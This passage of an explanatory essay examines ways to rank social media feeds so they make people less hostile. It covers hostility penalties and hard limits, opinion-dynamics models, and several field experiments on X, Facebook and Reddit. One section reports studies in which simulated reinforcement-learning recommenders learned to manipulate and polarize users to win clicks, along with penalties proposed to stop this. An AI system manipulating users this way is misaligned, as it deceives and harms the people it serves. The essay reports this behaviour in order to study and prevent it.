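*S* is the answer, on a scale from, say, −1 for "much worse" to +1 for "much better". Unlike a hostility classifier, the model can learn that a post angers one group of readers and reassures another. It can also learn that readers do not see the tenant's complaint as an attack, provided people in the sample have seen posts like hers.

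Survey answers are a weak measure because people may misjudge how content affects them. Someone who has despised the other party for years may honestly answer that a jibe made no difference. The few users who answer surveys may also react differently from those who ignore them.

The feeling thermometer would avoid asking people to explain their feelings. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a proposal by Stray to link thermometer answers to the posts users saw shortly beforehand. But a single post has a tiny effect compared with the differences between people. Suppose a post lowers its readers' ratings of the other party by a tenth of a degree, and those ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees. A platform that compared people who had seen the post with people who had not would need nearly a million in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Pooling thousands of similar posts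 in a model makes the task more realistic, but the model then learns about types of post and may misjudge unusual ones.

### Penalties and hard limits

All the formulas so far let engagement buy off the polarization measure. A post can be as hostile as it likes if enough people will reply to it. The alternative is a constraint, with which the software keeps the measure below a limit and maximises engagement within it:

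$$\max\ \text{engagement} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \overline{H} \le h$$

*H̄* is the average hostility score of the posts shown, and *h* is the limit. Suppose the feed has room for two of the three invented posts and the limit is 0.4. The library notice and the complaint average 0.4 and are the only pair allowed. Ranking with a penalty of 0.3 selects the same two. On election night, though, the jibe's chance of a reply doubles to 0.12. Its score with the penalty rises to 0.41, which puts it first, while the constraint still excludes it. A penalty fixes how much a given amount of hostility lowers a post's score but lets the feed's average hostility vary, whereas a constraint limits the average and lets the implied penalty vary.

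A limit on the average still allows a very hostile post if the feed also contains enough harmless ones. A limit on each post prevents this but makes the classifier's errors more serious. A limit of 0.5 per post would remove the tenant's complaint from the feed, whereas the penalty only moved it down one place.

Constraints have an advantage over penalties when the polarization measure is unreliable. With a penalty, every reduction in the measure improves a feed's score, so the ranking favours posts that the classifier wrongly rates as civil. With a constraint, further reductions don't improve the score while the feed is comfortably below its limit. This advantage disappears when the feed reaches the limit, because the ranking then favours engaging posts whose hostility the classifier has missed, as it would under a penalty.

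Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, compare the two approaches mathematically. They want to prevent filter bubbles, in which users see only what already interests them, so their rule concerns categories of content rather than hostility. Each user's chance of seeing a category must be at least γ times the average across all users. The platform can personalise fully when γ is 0 and must show everyone the same mix of categories when γ is 1.

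They then replaced the rule with a penalty for breaking it and calculated the best policy for a simulated platform, using 58 people's film ratings. When the penalty was small, the platform did best by accepting it and continuing to personalise, even with γ at 1. Giving everyone the same mix became the best policy only when the penalty exceeded about 0.2. A small λ on hostility could fail in the same way, by reducing the feed's score without changing which posts people see.

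Borgs and colleagues also show that the exact form of a constraint determines how much each group of users gives up. They first tried requiring every user's mix to stay within a fixed distance of the average. Suppose 70% of users want only left-leaning politics, 30% want only right-leaning politics, and no user's share of either may differ from the average by more than 35 percentage points. The platform then does best by leaving the majority's feed alone and filling half of the minority's with left-leaning posts. Under the revised rule, with γ at 0.5, the majority's feed becomes 15% right-leaning and the minority's 35% left-leaning, so both groups give something up, though the minority still gives up more.

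### Adding and replacing posts

Reordering can only use the posts that the feed has already gathered, and sometimes the helpful post is missing or unlikely to get enough engagement to rank high. For example, post D, a careful explanation of a disputed housing bill, might have a 0.04 chance of a like, a 0.01 chance of a reply and no hostility. It scores 0.09 and comes last both without a penalty and with λ at 0.3. λ would have to exceed 1.1 for post D to come first, and the tenant's complaint would then score −0.40.

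A platform that wants people to see the explanation can reserve a place for it. Replacing the jibe with the explanation lowers the feed's engagement by 0.26 and removes a post with a hostility score of 0.8, while the complaint stays where it was. But somebody must decide which posts deserve a reserved place, and on a political subject that choice is much more visible than a number in a formula.

### Choosing the weight

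To choose λ, a platform can try different values on random groups of users and record each group's engagement and measured hostility. Plotting one against the other gives a trade-off curve. For a feed with room for two of the four invented posts, the curve has three points. The last column of the table, which the engineers can't see, shows the average hostility if the complaint's true value is 0.1 and the classifier is right about the other posts.

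| λ | Posts shown | Total engagement | Average measured hostility | Average true hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | A, C | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | A, D | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 reduces engagement by 0.15 and measured hostility by 0.35. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces hostility by another 0.35 but engagement by 0.28, nearly twice as much as before. Each further reduction in hostility often loses more engagement, because the software first drops the posts that contribute the most hostility for the least engagement. Showing posts A and B together would produce less engagement and more measured hostility than showing A and C, so no sensible weight would select A and B.

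The curve doesn't show how much engagement a reduction in hostility is worth. A company might accept a fixed loss, such as 1% of visits, and choose the largest reduction possible within that limit. Or it might raise λ until the next reduction seems too small to justify the visits lost, which in this example probably means stopping at 0.3.

The true values make a stronger case for stopping there. The first increase in λ removes the jibe and reduces true hostility by as much as the measure falls. The second removes the tenant's complaint and reduces true hostility by only 0.05. The engineers' plot shows the same drop in measured hostility for both steps. To detect the difference, the platform would have to ask users in each group about the posts they saw, or have people read a sample of the posts removed by the higher weight.

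## Could a recommender be trained to change people's attitudes?

A hostility penalty acts only on the posts in the feed, so it can succeed without changing how users feel. A more ambitious objective would reward the system when users became less hostile, as measured by surveys weeks or months later. Stray thought that work on depolarizing feeds might lead to such an objective, and told Hendrix that people had begun to discuss training recommenders on measures of well-being and that measures of polarization could be used the same way.

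Such a target is hard to learn from, and it invites the objection that the system exists to manipulate its users.

### What the system would have to learn

The platform would need survey answers linked to a record of what each respondent had seen. A simple correlation between the two would mislead, since hostile people may seek out hostile posts. The system needs the effect of post *p* on user *u*:

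$$\Delta(u,p) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid u \text{ sees } p] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid u \text{ does not see } p]$$

To train a recommender to change attitudes, a platform would have to estimate how seeing a post changes a user's later attitude, such as their thermometer rating of the other party. It can't observe the same user both with and without the post, so it has to randomly vary who sees it and compare similar users. Predicting likes is easier because users can't like a post they haven't seen, so the platform only has to predict what they do when they see it.

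The effects are also small. Stray told Hendrix about an experiment in which people subscribed for a month to news sources from the other political side. Affective polarization fell by one point, which is about how much it rises in the United States in two years. If a point is one degree on a feeling thermometer, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, a platform would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a change. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce that number. Even then, the platform would learn only that a month of different news had an effect, not which posts caused it.

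An engineer who must wait three months for the answers before judging each version of a feed can try only four versions in a row each year. Engineers usually shorten the wait by using a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the later one. Suppose that in past experiments, feeds that warmed users' feelings by two degrees after a week had warmed them by half a degree after three months. The platform could then assume that a quarter of any one-week change will remain after three months.

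That assumption is safe only if new feeds produce lasting change in the same way as the old ones. Jokes about politicians might put people in a good mood for a week and have no effect after that. Getting to know a reasonable opponent might do little in the first week and more later. The surrogate is another proxy, so a system that optimised the one-week answer would choose the jokes.

Measuring polarization too early can favour a recommender that makes it worse in the long run. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 social media users who moved towards opinions close to their own, ignored distant ones and sometimes unfollowed the people who held them. One recommender chose posts that matched each user's opinion, and another chose posts by people with similar contacts. Matching by opinion split the network into like-minded groups before the groups'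 opinions moved apart, which delayed polarization but made it more intense in the end. Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms should intervene first in the content people see and later, as the network develops, in whom they are connected to.

Engineers often handle delayed results with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of choices pay off. The software has a summary of the user's recent behaviour, recommends something, receives a reward and repeats the process. It learns to maximise a total such as

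$$r_0 + \delta r_1 + \delta^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If δ is 0, the system is myopic and only the next click matters. If δ is close to 1, it will give up a click now to gain several later. With an attitude objective, the main reward would be a survey answer at the end of thousands of recommendations, and the software would have to work out which of them deserved the credit. This takes far more trials than surveys could supply, so engineers would probably train the system largely on simulated users. The results would then depend on how the simulated users change their minds.

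### Minimising polarization in a mathematical model

Many researchers simulate opinions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each person *i* has an innate opinion *s*, which never changes, and an expressed opinion *z*, which she repeatedly updates to a weighted average of her innate opinion and what her contacts express:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The weight *w* is the strength of the link between two people, and a recommender could change it by showing them more or less of each other's posts.

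Suppose two people have innate opinions of +1 and −1 and are joined by a link of weight *w*. By symmetry, their expressed opinions settle at *z* and −*z*, so *z* = (1 − *wz*)/(1 + *w*), which gives *z* = 1/(1 + 2*w*). A stronger link therefore brings their expressed opinions closer together.

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, define polarization as the sum of everyone's squared distances from the average opinion. Disagreement is the squared difference between two linked people, multiplied by the weight of their link and added up over all links. For the two people,

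$$P = \frac{2}{(1+2w)^2}, \qquad D = \frac{4w}{(1+2w)^2}$$

| Link weight | Settled opinions | Polarization | Disagreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 4 | ±0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A recommender that minimised only disagreement would cut the link between the two people. They would never see an opposing view, so disagreement would be zero, but polarization would be at its highest. A company that measured only quarrels between users could make this mistake.

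Very strong links also bring disagreement close to zero, because the two people end up with almost the same opinion. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (2019) points out that minimising disagreement alone may lead to consensus, and that strengthening all the links can lower both disagreement and polarization. In the two-person case, disagreement peaks at a link weight of 0.5. A system that lowered disagreement in small steps would therefore weaken a link that started at 0.4 and strengthen one that started at 0.6.

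Musco and colleagues avoid this by minimising the sum of polarization and disagreement. For the two people, the sum is 2/(1 + 2*w), which falls as the link gets stronger. They prove that in any network the sum, unlike disagreement alone, is a convex function of the link weights, so a method that improves it step by step can't get stuck at a point that isn't the true minimum.

They also fix the total weight of all links, which forces the recommender to choose whom to connect. Suppose three people hold opinions of 0, 0 and 1, and a platform can suggest one link of weight 1. Linking the two who agree causes no disagreement but leaves polarization at 0.67. Linking one of them to the third person lowers polarization to 0.22 and creates disagreement of 0.11, so the sum of polarization and disagreement is 0.33, half as large as with the first link.

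Musco and colleagues applied the method to data on 556 Reddit users who discussed politics. By rearranging the links without adding to their total weight, they reduced the sum from 138 to 0.0022. For 548 Twitter users who had discussed an election in Delhi, the sum fell from 200 to 30. The best networks looked almost random, without separate camps.

These reductions happened only in the model. No Reddit user got a new contact or changed an opinion, and a real platform can't make people listen to whomever it chooses. The goal is also questionable, because when the sum is nearly zero, the simulated users all express practically the same opinion. The model has then eliminated issue polarization by eliminating disagreement. Ovadya and Thorburn, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say that by reducing division they don't mean "making everyone believe the same things". The model also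 has no variable for how people feel about those who disagree with them.

Musco and colleagues also consider changing innate opinions directly, as targeted advertisements or recommendations might. Given a limited budget for changing opinions, their algorithm calculates whose to change and by how much. It tends to pick people with high opinion scores, but its choices also depend on the shape of the network. In one simulation with a small budget, it changed other people's opinions but not that of the person with the highest score. The basic version can only lower scores, so if 0 and 1 stood for two parties' positions, it would move people only toward the party at 0.

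### Controllers that learn from clicks

A real platform doesn't know its users' opinions or how strongly they influence each other. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that uses only clicks to estimate the information it needs. It keeps adjusting the recommendations to balance increasing clicks against reducing polarization.

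They tested it on simulated users who follow an extended Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which recommended posts also move users' opinions towards the posts' positions. In their example of clicking behaviour, a user with opinion *x* clicks on a post with position *p* with probability ½ + ½*xp*, with both on a scale from −1 to 1. A user at 0.5 clicks on a neutral post half the time and on the most extreme post from her own side three-quarters of the time. A recommender optimised only for clicks would show her the extreme post and make her more extreme. In the simulation, the controller reduced polarization significantly and kept engagement high.

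Its measure of polarization is how far opinions are from neutral. If everyone strongly supported the same reform, the population would get the worst possible score even though nobody disagreed. A controller that perfectly minimised this measure would push people towards the middle on every question.

Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2019), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, tried to reduce polarization by adding artificial users to a recommender's data. They chose the artificial users' ratings so that the system's predictions for real users would differ less from person to person. Adding about 1% more users typically improved their measures of polarization or fairness by about half. Their polarization measure is the spread of predicted ratings, which can shrink while people's tastes and opinions stay the same.

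None of this work has tested whether such a system changes real people's attitudes, and the models make different assumptions about the effect of contact between opponents. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, contact always brings people closer. In the model used by Zhao and colleagues, people ignore opinions too far from their own. Other researchers assume that opposing views make people more partisan. A recommender trained on users simulated with the Friedkin–Johnsen model would learn to mix opponents together, which would increase polarization if opposing views actually make people more partisan. Mixing may also make little difference, since the Meta experiment that showed people fewer like-minded posts detected no change in affective polarization.

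### A system can learn to manipulate its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders that maximise engagement over a long period. A recommendation can earn a click, but it can also change the user's opinions and so affect later clicks. If people with certain opinions click more, the system has an incentive to produce those opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a recommender as tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected users' preferences.

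The simulated recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A moderate left-wing user starts with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Simulated users become more partisan when they are shown articles from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side.

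If the recommender always shows this user left-wing articles and her opinions stay the same, it gets an average of 9 clicks. Suppose instead that it starts with eight right-wing articles, and that these raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 60% (an invented figure). It then gets an average of 0.8 clicks from the first eight articles and 13.2 from the other 22, or 14 in total. Annoying her first gets more clicks overall as long as it raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing article above about 37%.

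The recommender learned to polarize users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side the user was on, then showed mostly opposing articles, and in the second half showed mostly articles from the user's own side. Left-wing users therefore saw mostly right-wing articles before mostly left-wing ones, and right-wing users saw the reverse. The recommender used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training, but not on centrists, because it could not change their preferences. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards, so the platform would have lost little by avoiding the polarizing strategy. Repeated training still kept producing it.

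The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy if one exists, but not that one exists on a real platform, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect of opposing articles into their simulated users. They based this effect on experiments with Twitter users, but describe their version as greatly simplified.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found similar behaviour and tried to prevent it. The simulated users behave more predictably when they have certain preferences, which makes them easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove nearly all of them towards one such set of preferences. A recommender trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so planning ahead made the problem worse but wasn't its only cause.

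To decide which changes are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, which they treat as an approximation of natural change. For each baseline, they ask how much the user, with those preferences, would have valued the posts that the recommender led her to choose.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
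|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users with either set of baseline preferences would have disliked what it got them to choose. Adding the two baselines to the objective corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. The correction also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model learned from past behaviour, which is all a real platform would have. However, they deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation increased engagement, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how much of this kind of manipulation happens in practice.

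### Safeguards against manipulation also resist depolarization

The penalty used by Carroll and colleagues conflicts with the goal of changing attitudes, because it discourages all changes that a random feed would not produce. Suppose a user rates the other party at 20 degrees and would still do so after months of random posts. A recommender that raised her rating to 30 would depart from that baseline as far as one that lowered it to 10. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, since they can't list every safe one.

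A platform could penalise the system for making users more hostile than the baseline, without rewarding it for making them friendlier. This would suit Stray's narrower aim of stopping the optimisation from creating conflict as a side effect. But the platform would still have to estimate the baseline, and a random selection from a hostile platform could itself make people more hostile.

Another safeguard is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for showing her what that model predicts she would have liked, so that it gets no reward for changing her mind. But Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change their minds for their own reasons. Someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting a feed based on her old interests. They conclude that there is no quick fix, but suggest, as a direction for research, a system that combines several recommenders,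 with a short-term one for the user's engagement and long-term ones for the interests of other groups, such as creators or society at large.

If lower polarization counts as one of society's interests, though, a long-term recommender serving those interests would have an incentive to change users' attitudes. When the objective is engagement, changing users is an unwanted means of getting clicks, and a designer can try to remove the incentive to do it. That wouldn't work for a recommender meant to change attitudes, because removing the incentive would also remove the objective.

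### Is any ranking neutral?

Stray replied to Hendrix that "there's no neutrality here", because every feed affects its users somehow. He compared this influence to education and public health, so for him the question is which kinds are legitimate. He admitted that this leaves open who gets to decide.

Stray is right that influence alone can't be the objection. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender trained to change attitudes tampers with its users whenever it succeeds, but so does a teacher who assigns a book in the hope of changing a pupil's mind. Their simulated recommender also gives Stray some support, since it polarized users even though nobody had made that its objective.

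But his reply doesn't show that a platform may choose posts in order to change attitudes. A newspaper inevitably affects what its readers think of the government, but those readers would be outraged if it secretly chose each person's articles to produce a particular opinion. Pupils and their parents know that a school is teaching, and they can read the textbook. A health campaign usually states its purpose and shows many people the same poster. A feed trained to change attitudes would choose different posts for each person, and its engineers might not know why those posts worked. The platform could publish its aim and ask users to opt in, which would answer much of the complaint about secrecy, but users still couldn't judge methods that nobody had described to them.

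In an experiment on real feeds, seven weeks of X's algorithm did not detectably change affective polarization, so a feed with no attitude objective may do less harm to users' feelings than Stray feared, at least over that period. Changing those feelings may also be harder for any recommender than it was in the simulations. However, X's feed was not designed to find the posts that change people most, so the experiment can't show how much a system trained to do that would change them.

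Penalising a predicted rise in hostility is easier to defend than rewarding a predicted fall, because the platform is only trying to avoid making its users more hostile. But both require the same model of how each post changes each person's hostility, and a company that had built one could also use it to increase hostility.

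## What happened when less divisive rankings were tested?

Researchers have tested less hostile rankings on a mock feed, on X, and on Facebook, Reddit and X together. Each time, participants' feelings about the other party improved a little. Their ratings on the feeling thermometer were about five degrees warmer after a few minutes with the mock feed and about two degrees warmer after a week on X. The change over several months on the three platforms was probably smaller. Where researchers also asked about political violence or undemocratic practices, they detected no change.

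### A mock feed of political posts

Jia and colleagues built a website that looked like a social media feed and filled it with real political posts from Facebook. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six versions of the feed or to no feed, with about 200 people in each group. The engagement version ranked posts by their total likes, comments, shares and other reactions. The downranking version put posts at the bottom if human raters had scored them high on the eight-part antidemocratic scale.

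People with the downranking feed rated the other party about 5 degrees warmer than people with the engagement feed did, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Replacing the worst posts with more democratic ones made a difference of 4.5 degrees. Covering the worst posts with a warning worked less well, especially for Republicans, and readers of that feed were much more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech. A feed that balanced left-wing and right-wing posts was hardly better than the engagement feed.

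However, a plain chronological feed did as well as the downranking feed, at 4.8 degrees. The study therefore shows that ranking by engagement made people more hostile, but not that a platform needs to measure hostility to fix the problem. On real platforms, chronological feeds have not reduced hostility this way, perhaps because real feeds contain much less politics than a politics-only website.

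The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the p-values they print for the downranking and replacement feeds (0.02 and 0.04) are what uncorrected tests would give. A standard correction for 21 pairs of groups would require a p-value of about 0.002. A second experiment on 558 people, this time with GPT-4 rating the posts, strengthens the evidence. It again found a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between the downranking and engagement feeds.

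### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

A mock feed can't show what happens when people read posts from accounts they chose, alongside non-political posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) therefore reordered people's own feeds on X. They describe the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint of an article that *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there counted how many of the eight antidemocratic attitudes each political post expressed, and the software treated posts with at least four as hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order, without help from X.

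The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. The researchers left every feed unchanged for the first three days, then spent a week pushing hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and adding hostile posts to the feeds of others. Each treatment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
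| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while reading the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Testing both directions makes the result more convincing, because a flaw that made every treated group report warmer feelings would not have made the second group report colder ones. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience on X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects were similar for both parties.

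The two treatments changed feelings by similar amounts, even though the first removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the second added only about four. Before the treatment, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about a tenth, or roughly 17, were hostile. If the effect depended only on the number of hostile posts, removing them should have had nearly four times the effect of adding them. The confidence intervals are wide enough for the similarity to be due to chance. But a few prominent hostile posts may account for most of the effect, in which case removing most of the hostility from a feed would achieve less than a platform might hope.

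The researchers found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reposted. But the change could still reduce engagement. The repost rate was 0.46% in the group with fewer hostile posts, more than a third lower than the 0.74% among its controls, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

The effects on anger and sadness were also gone by the final survey, which asked how people had felt over the previous week. The effect on warmth remained, but that survey came only a day after the experiment ended. The sample was also unusual, because Piccardi and colleagues accepted only Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The 5% rule excluded about a quarter of the people they screened.

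### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest test is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues used a similar browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for ideas on how to rank posts, had experts judge the entries, and chose three. They added two of their own, based on Jigsaw's Perspective classifiers.

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
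- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied expectations, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
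- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The final sample was 9,386 people. About two in seven were controls, whose feeds passed through the same server unchanged. Averaged over all five rankings, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The results for each ranking are below. The index and user experience are in standard deviations, and time on a desktop computer is in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level before any correction for multiple tests.

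| Ranking | Polarization index | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
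| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The differences between rankings are about as large as the uncertainty in each estimate, so the results do not clearly show which ranking worked best. Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two Perspective rankings, although only one of them had a significant effect. The weak result for Diverse Approval is not good evidence against bridging in general, because the team never systematically checked whether real Republicans and Democrats agreed with the language model's predictions.

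Add News worked as well as any of the others, even though it removed nothing. It was designed to teach people about current events, but it had no detectable effect on how much they knew about them.

### How 0.027 standard deviations and 1.5 degrees fit together

Stray and colleagues also report that the thermometer gap between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which at first sight doesn't match the fall in the index. The gap averaged about 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 35, so a fall of 1.48 degrees is 0.042 standard deviations. The index also includes how comfortable people are with friends from each party, and the gap on that question narrowed by 0.034 standard deviations. An index made from the two should have fallen by about 0.04 standard deviations, but the reported fall is only two-thirds of that.

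The explanation seems to be in how the researchers built the index. They standardised the answers to four questions, two about each party, and averaged them after reversing the ones about the other party. On this scale, feelings about people's own party fell by 0.028 and feelings about the other party rose by 0.025, so the index fell by

$$\frac{0.028 + 0.025}{2} \approx 0.027$$

The index averages several answers that aren't perfectly correlated, so it varies less from person to person than each answer does. Relative to the index's own spread, the change of 0.027 is therefore larger, probably about 0.04.

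The change is tiny by either figure. If answers are normally distributed, a difference of 0.042 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would have a smaller thermometer gap than a randomly chosen control about 51% of the time.

The thermometer result is also less certain than the index, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The thermometer result is not, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. The warming towards the other party and the cooling towards people's own party are not significant separately either.

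Stray and colleagues found that the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. They describe this as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but the X experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. About half of the fall in Stray and colleagues' index came from people cooling towards their own side. If the same was true of the warmth gap, participants warmed to the other party by about 0.7 degrees, a third of the change on X.

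### How secure is the result?

The researchers registered ten main outcomes before the experiment and report no correction for multiple tests. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, ten tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005. The fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not meet that threshold, but the slight worsening of user experience would.

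That correction may be too severe here. Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, so the team did not pick polarization out of ten results after the fact. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all five groups share the same controls. If the controls became slightly more polarized for some other reason, every ranking would appear to reduce polarization. The X experiment is better support because it found an effect in different participants.

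The rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, how much violence people thought their opponents would support, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. Responses to a short question in the feed about feelings towards the other party also showed no effect, although few people answered it. Trust in people in general, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

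Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, and only 53% of those answered either of the later surveys. The last survey, in January 2025, had 3,739 responses, but the team had hoped to keep as many as 12,000 people. Dropout was about the same in every group, so the comparison with the controls is probably fair, but it applies only to people willing to stay in the study.

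The surveys also covered less than six months of treatment. The two Perspective rankings began in early September and the others in October, with Facebook last, so by the January survey nobody had used an altered feed for more than about four and a half months. The reported effect averages that survey with one taken just before the November election, when some participants had been using an altered Facebook feed for only a week or two.

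The extension also could not change what people saw on their phones. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in a desktop browser, so they may have done most of their scrolling in unaltered feeds. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the experiment, the estimated reduction in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the effect may have come from X, but the smaller sample makes it hard to be sure.

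Jigsaw helped pay for the experiment, including the two rankings that used its classifiers, and its staff are among the authors. One of those rankings was among the two that clearly worked. Jigsaw's involvement is only a weak reason to distrust the overall finding, because preregistration left the team less room to choose flattering results and Add News did just as well without Jigsaw's classifiers. It would still be useful for somebody else to test the successful ranking that used them.

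The published analysis is unfinished. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team calls it an initial paper in its announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The paper doesn't yet include the planned comparison between people whose feeds were full of politics or toxic posts and people who saw little of either. If the rankings work by removing hostility, they should have had the largest effect on the first group.

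### Did people use the platforms less?

The announcement's title is slightly more positive than the results. In the pooled results, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook (about 7%) and 12 seconds less on Reddit (about 11%), but 19 seconds more on X (about 11%). Across all three platforms, time fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level.

Even these figures probably describe only the two Perspective rankings. The supplement gives practically identical estimates for those two alone and for all five together, even though Diverse Approval reduced time on X. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people who enrolled on the same day, using data from the same calendar date and the same number of days from the start of their treatment. The model treated most of the controls as starting in September, so participants whose rankings began in October had hardly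 any matching controls. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of 17 seconds on Facebook and a rise of 8 seconds on X.

The increase in time spent on X is still interesting because most of the rankings produced it. If X had already tuned its feed to keep people there as long as possible, outsiders who reordered it for another purpose should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could improve their feeds for society without losing business. That is plausible for X, but their results for Facebook suggest the opposite.

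People reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting content and content that was "bad for the world". The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings caused most of the decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed posts to make room. Stray and colleagues suggest that users may have missed the removed posts, or disliked gloomy news and having their preconceptions contradicted. The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones didn't clearly worsen people's reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five, though the evidence for preferring it is weak.

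### What Facebook found when it tried

Facebook had once considered a similar trade-off for its whole audience. Jia and colleagues mention that it surveyed users about whether posts were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* in November 2020 that the company had trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and had tested demoting them. The demotion made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and adopted a weaker demotion, which left more of these posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits.

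Facebook's trial was much closer to a real product change than any of the academic experiments, because the company could change the ranking on phones as well as in browsers and measure small changes in visits. It suggests the first X experiment may have been too small to detect a commercial cost. But the *Times* reported no effect on how users felt about each other, so the trial is better evidence of what a company will accept than of whether the demotion reduced polarization.

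### Perceptions and simulations

Feeds can also be tested on whether they give people an accurate impression of others. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports an eight-week experiment on Bluesky with 2,000 American partisans. They received an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a new feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. The new feed reduced the amount of moralised and emotional content people saw about the other side, and gave them a more accurate idea of what other users considered normal in political discussion. That accuracy may be valuable in itself, even if people still dislike their opponents after learning that they are milder than expected.

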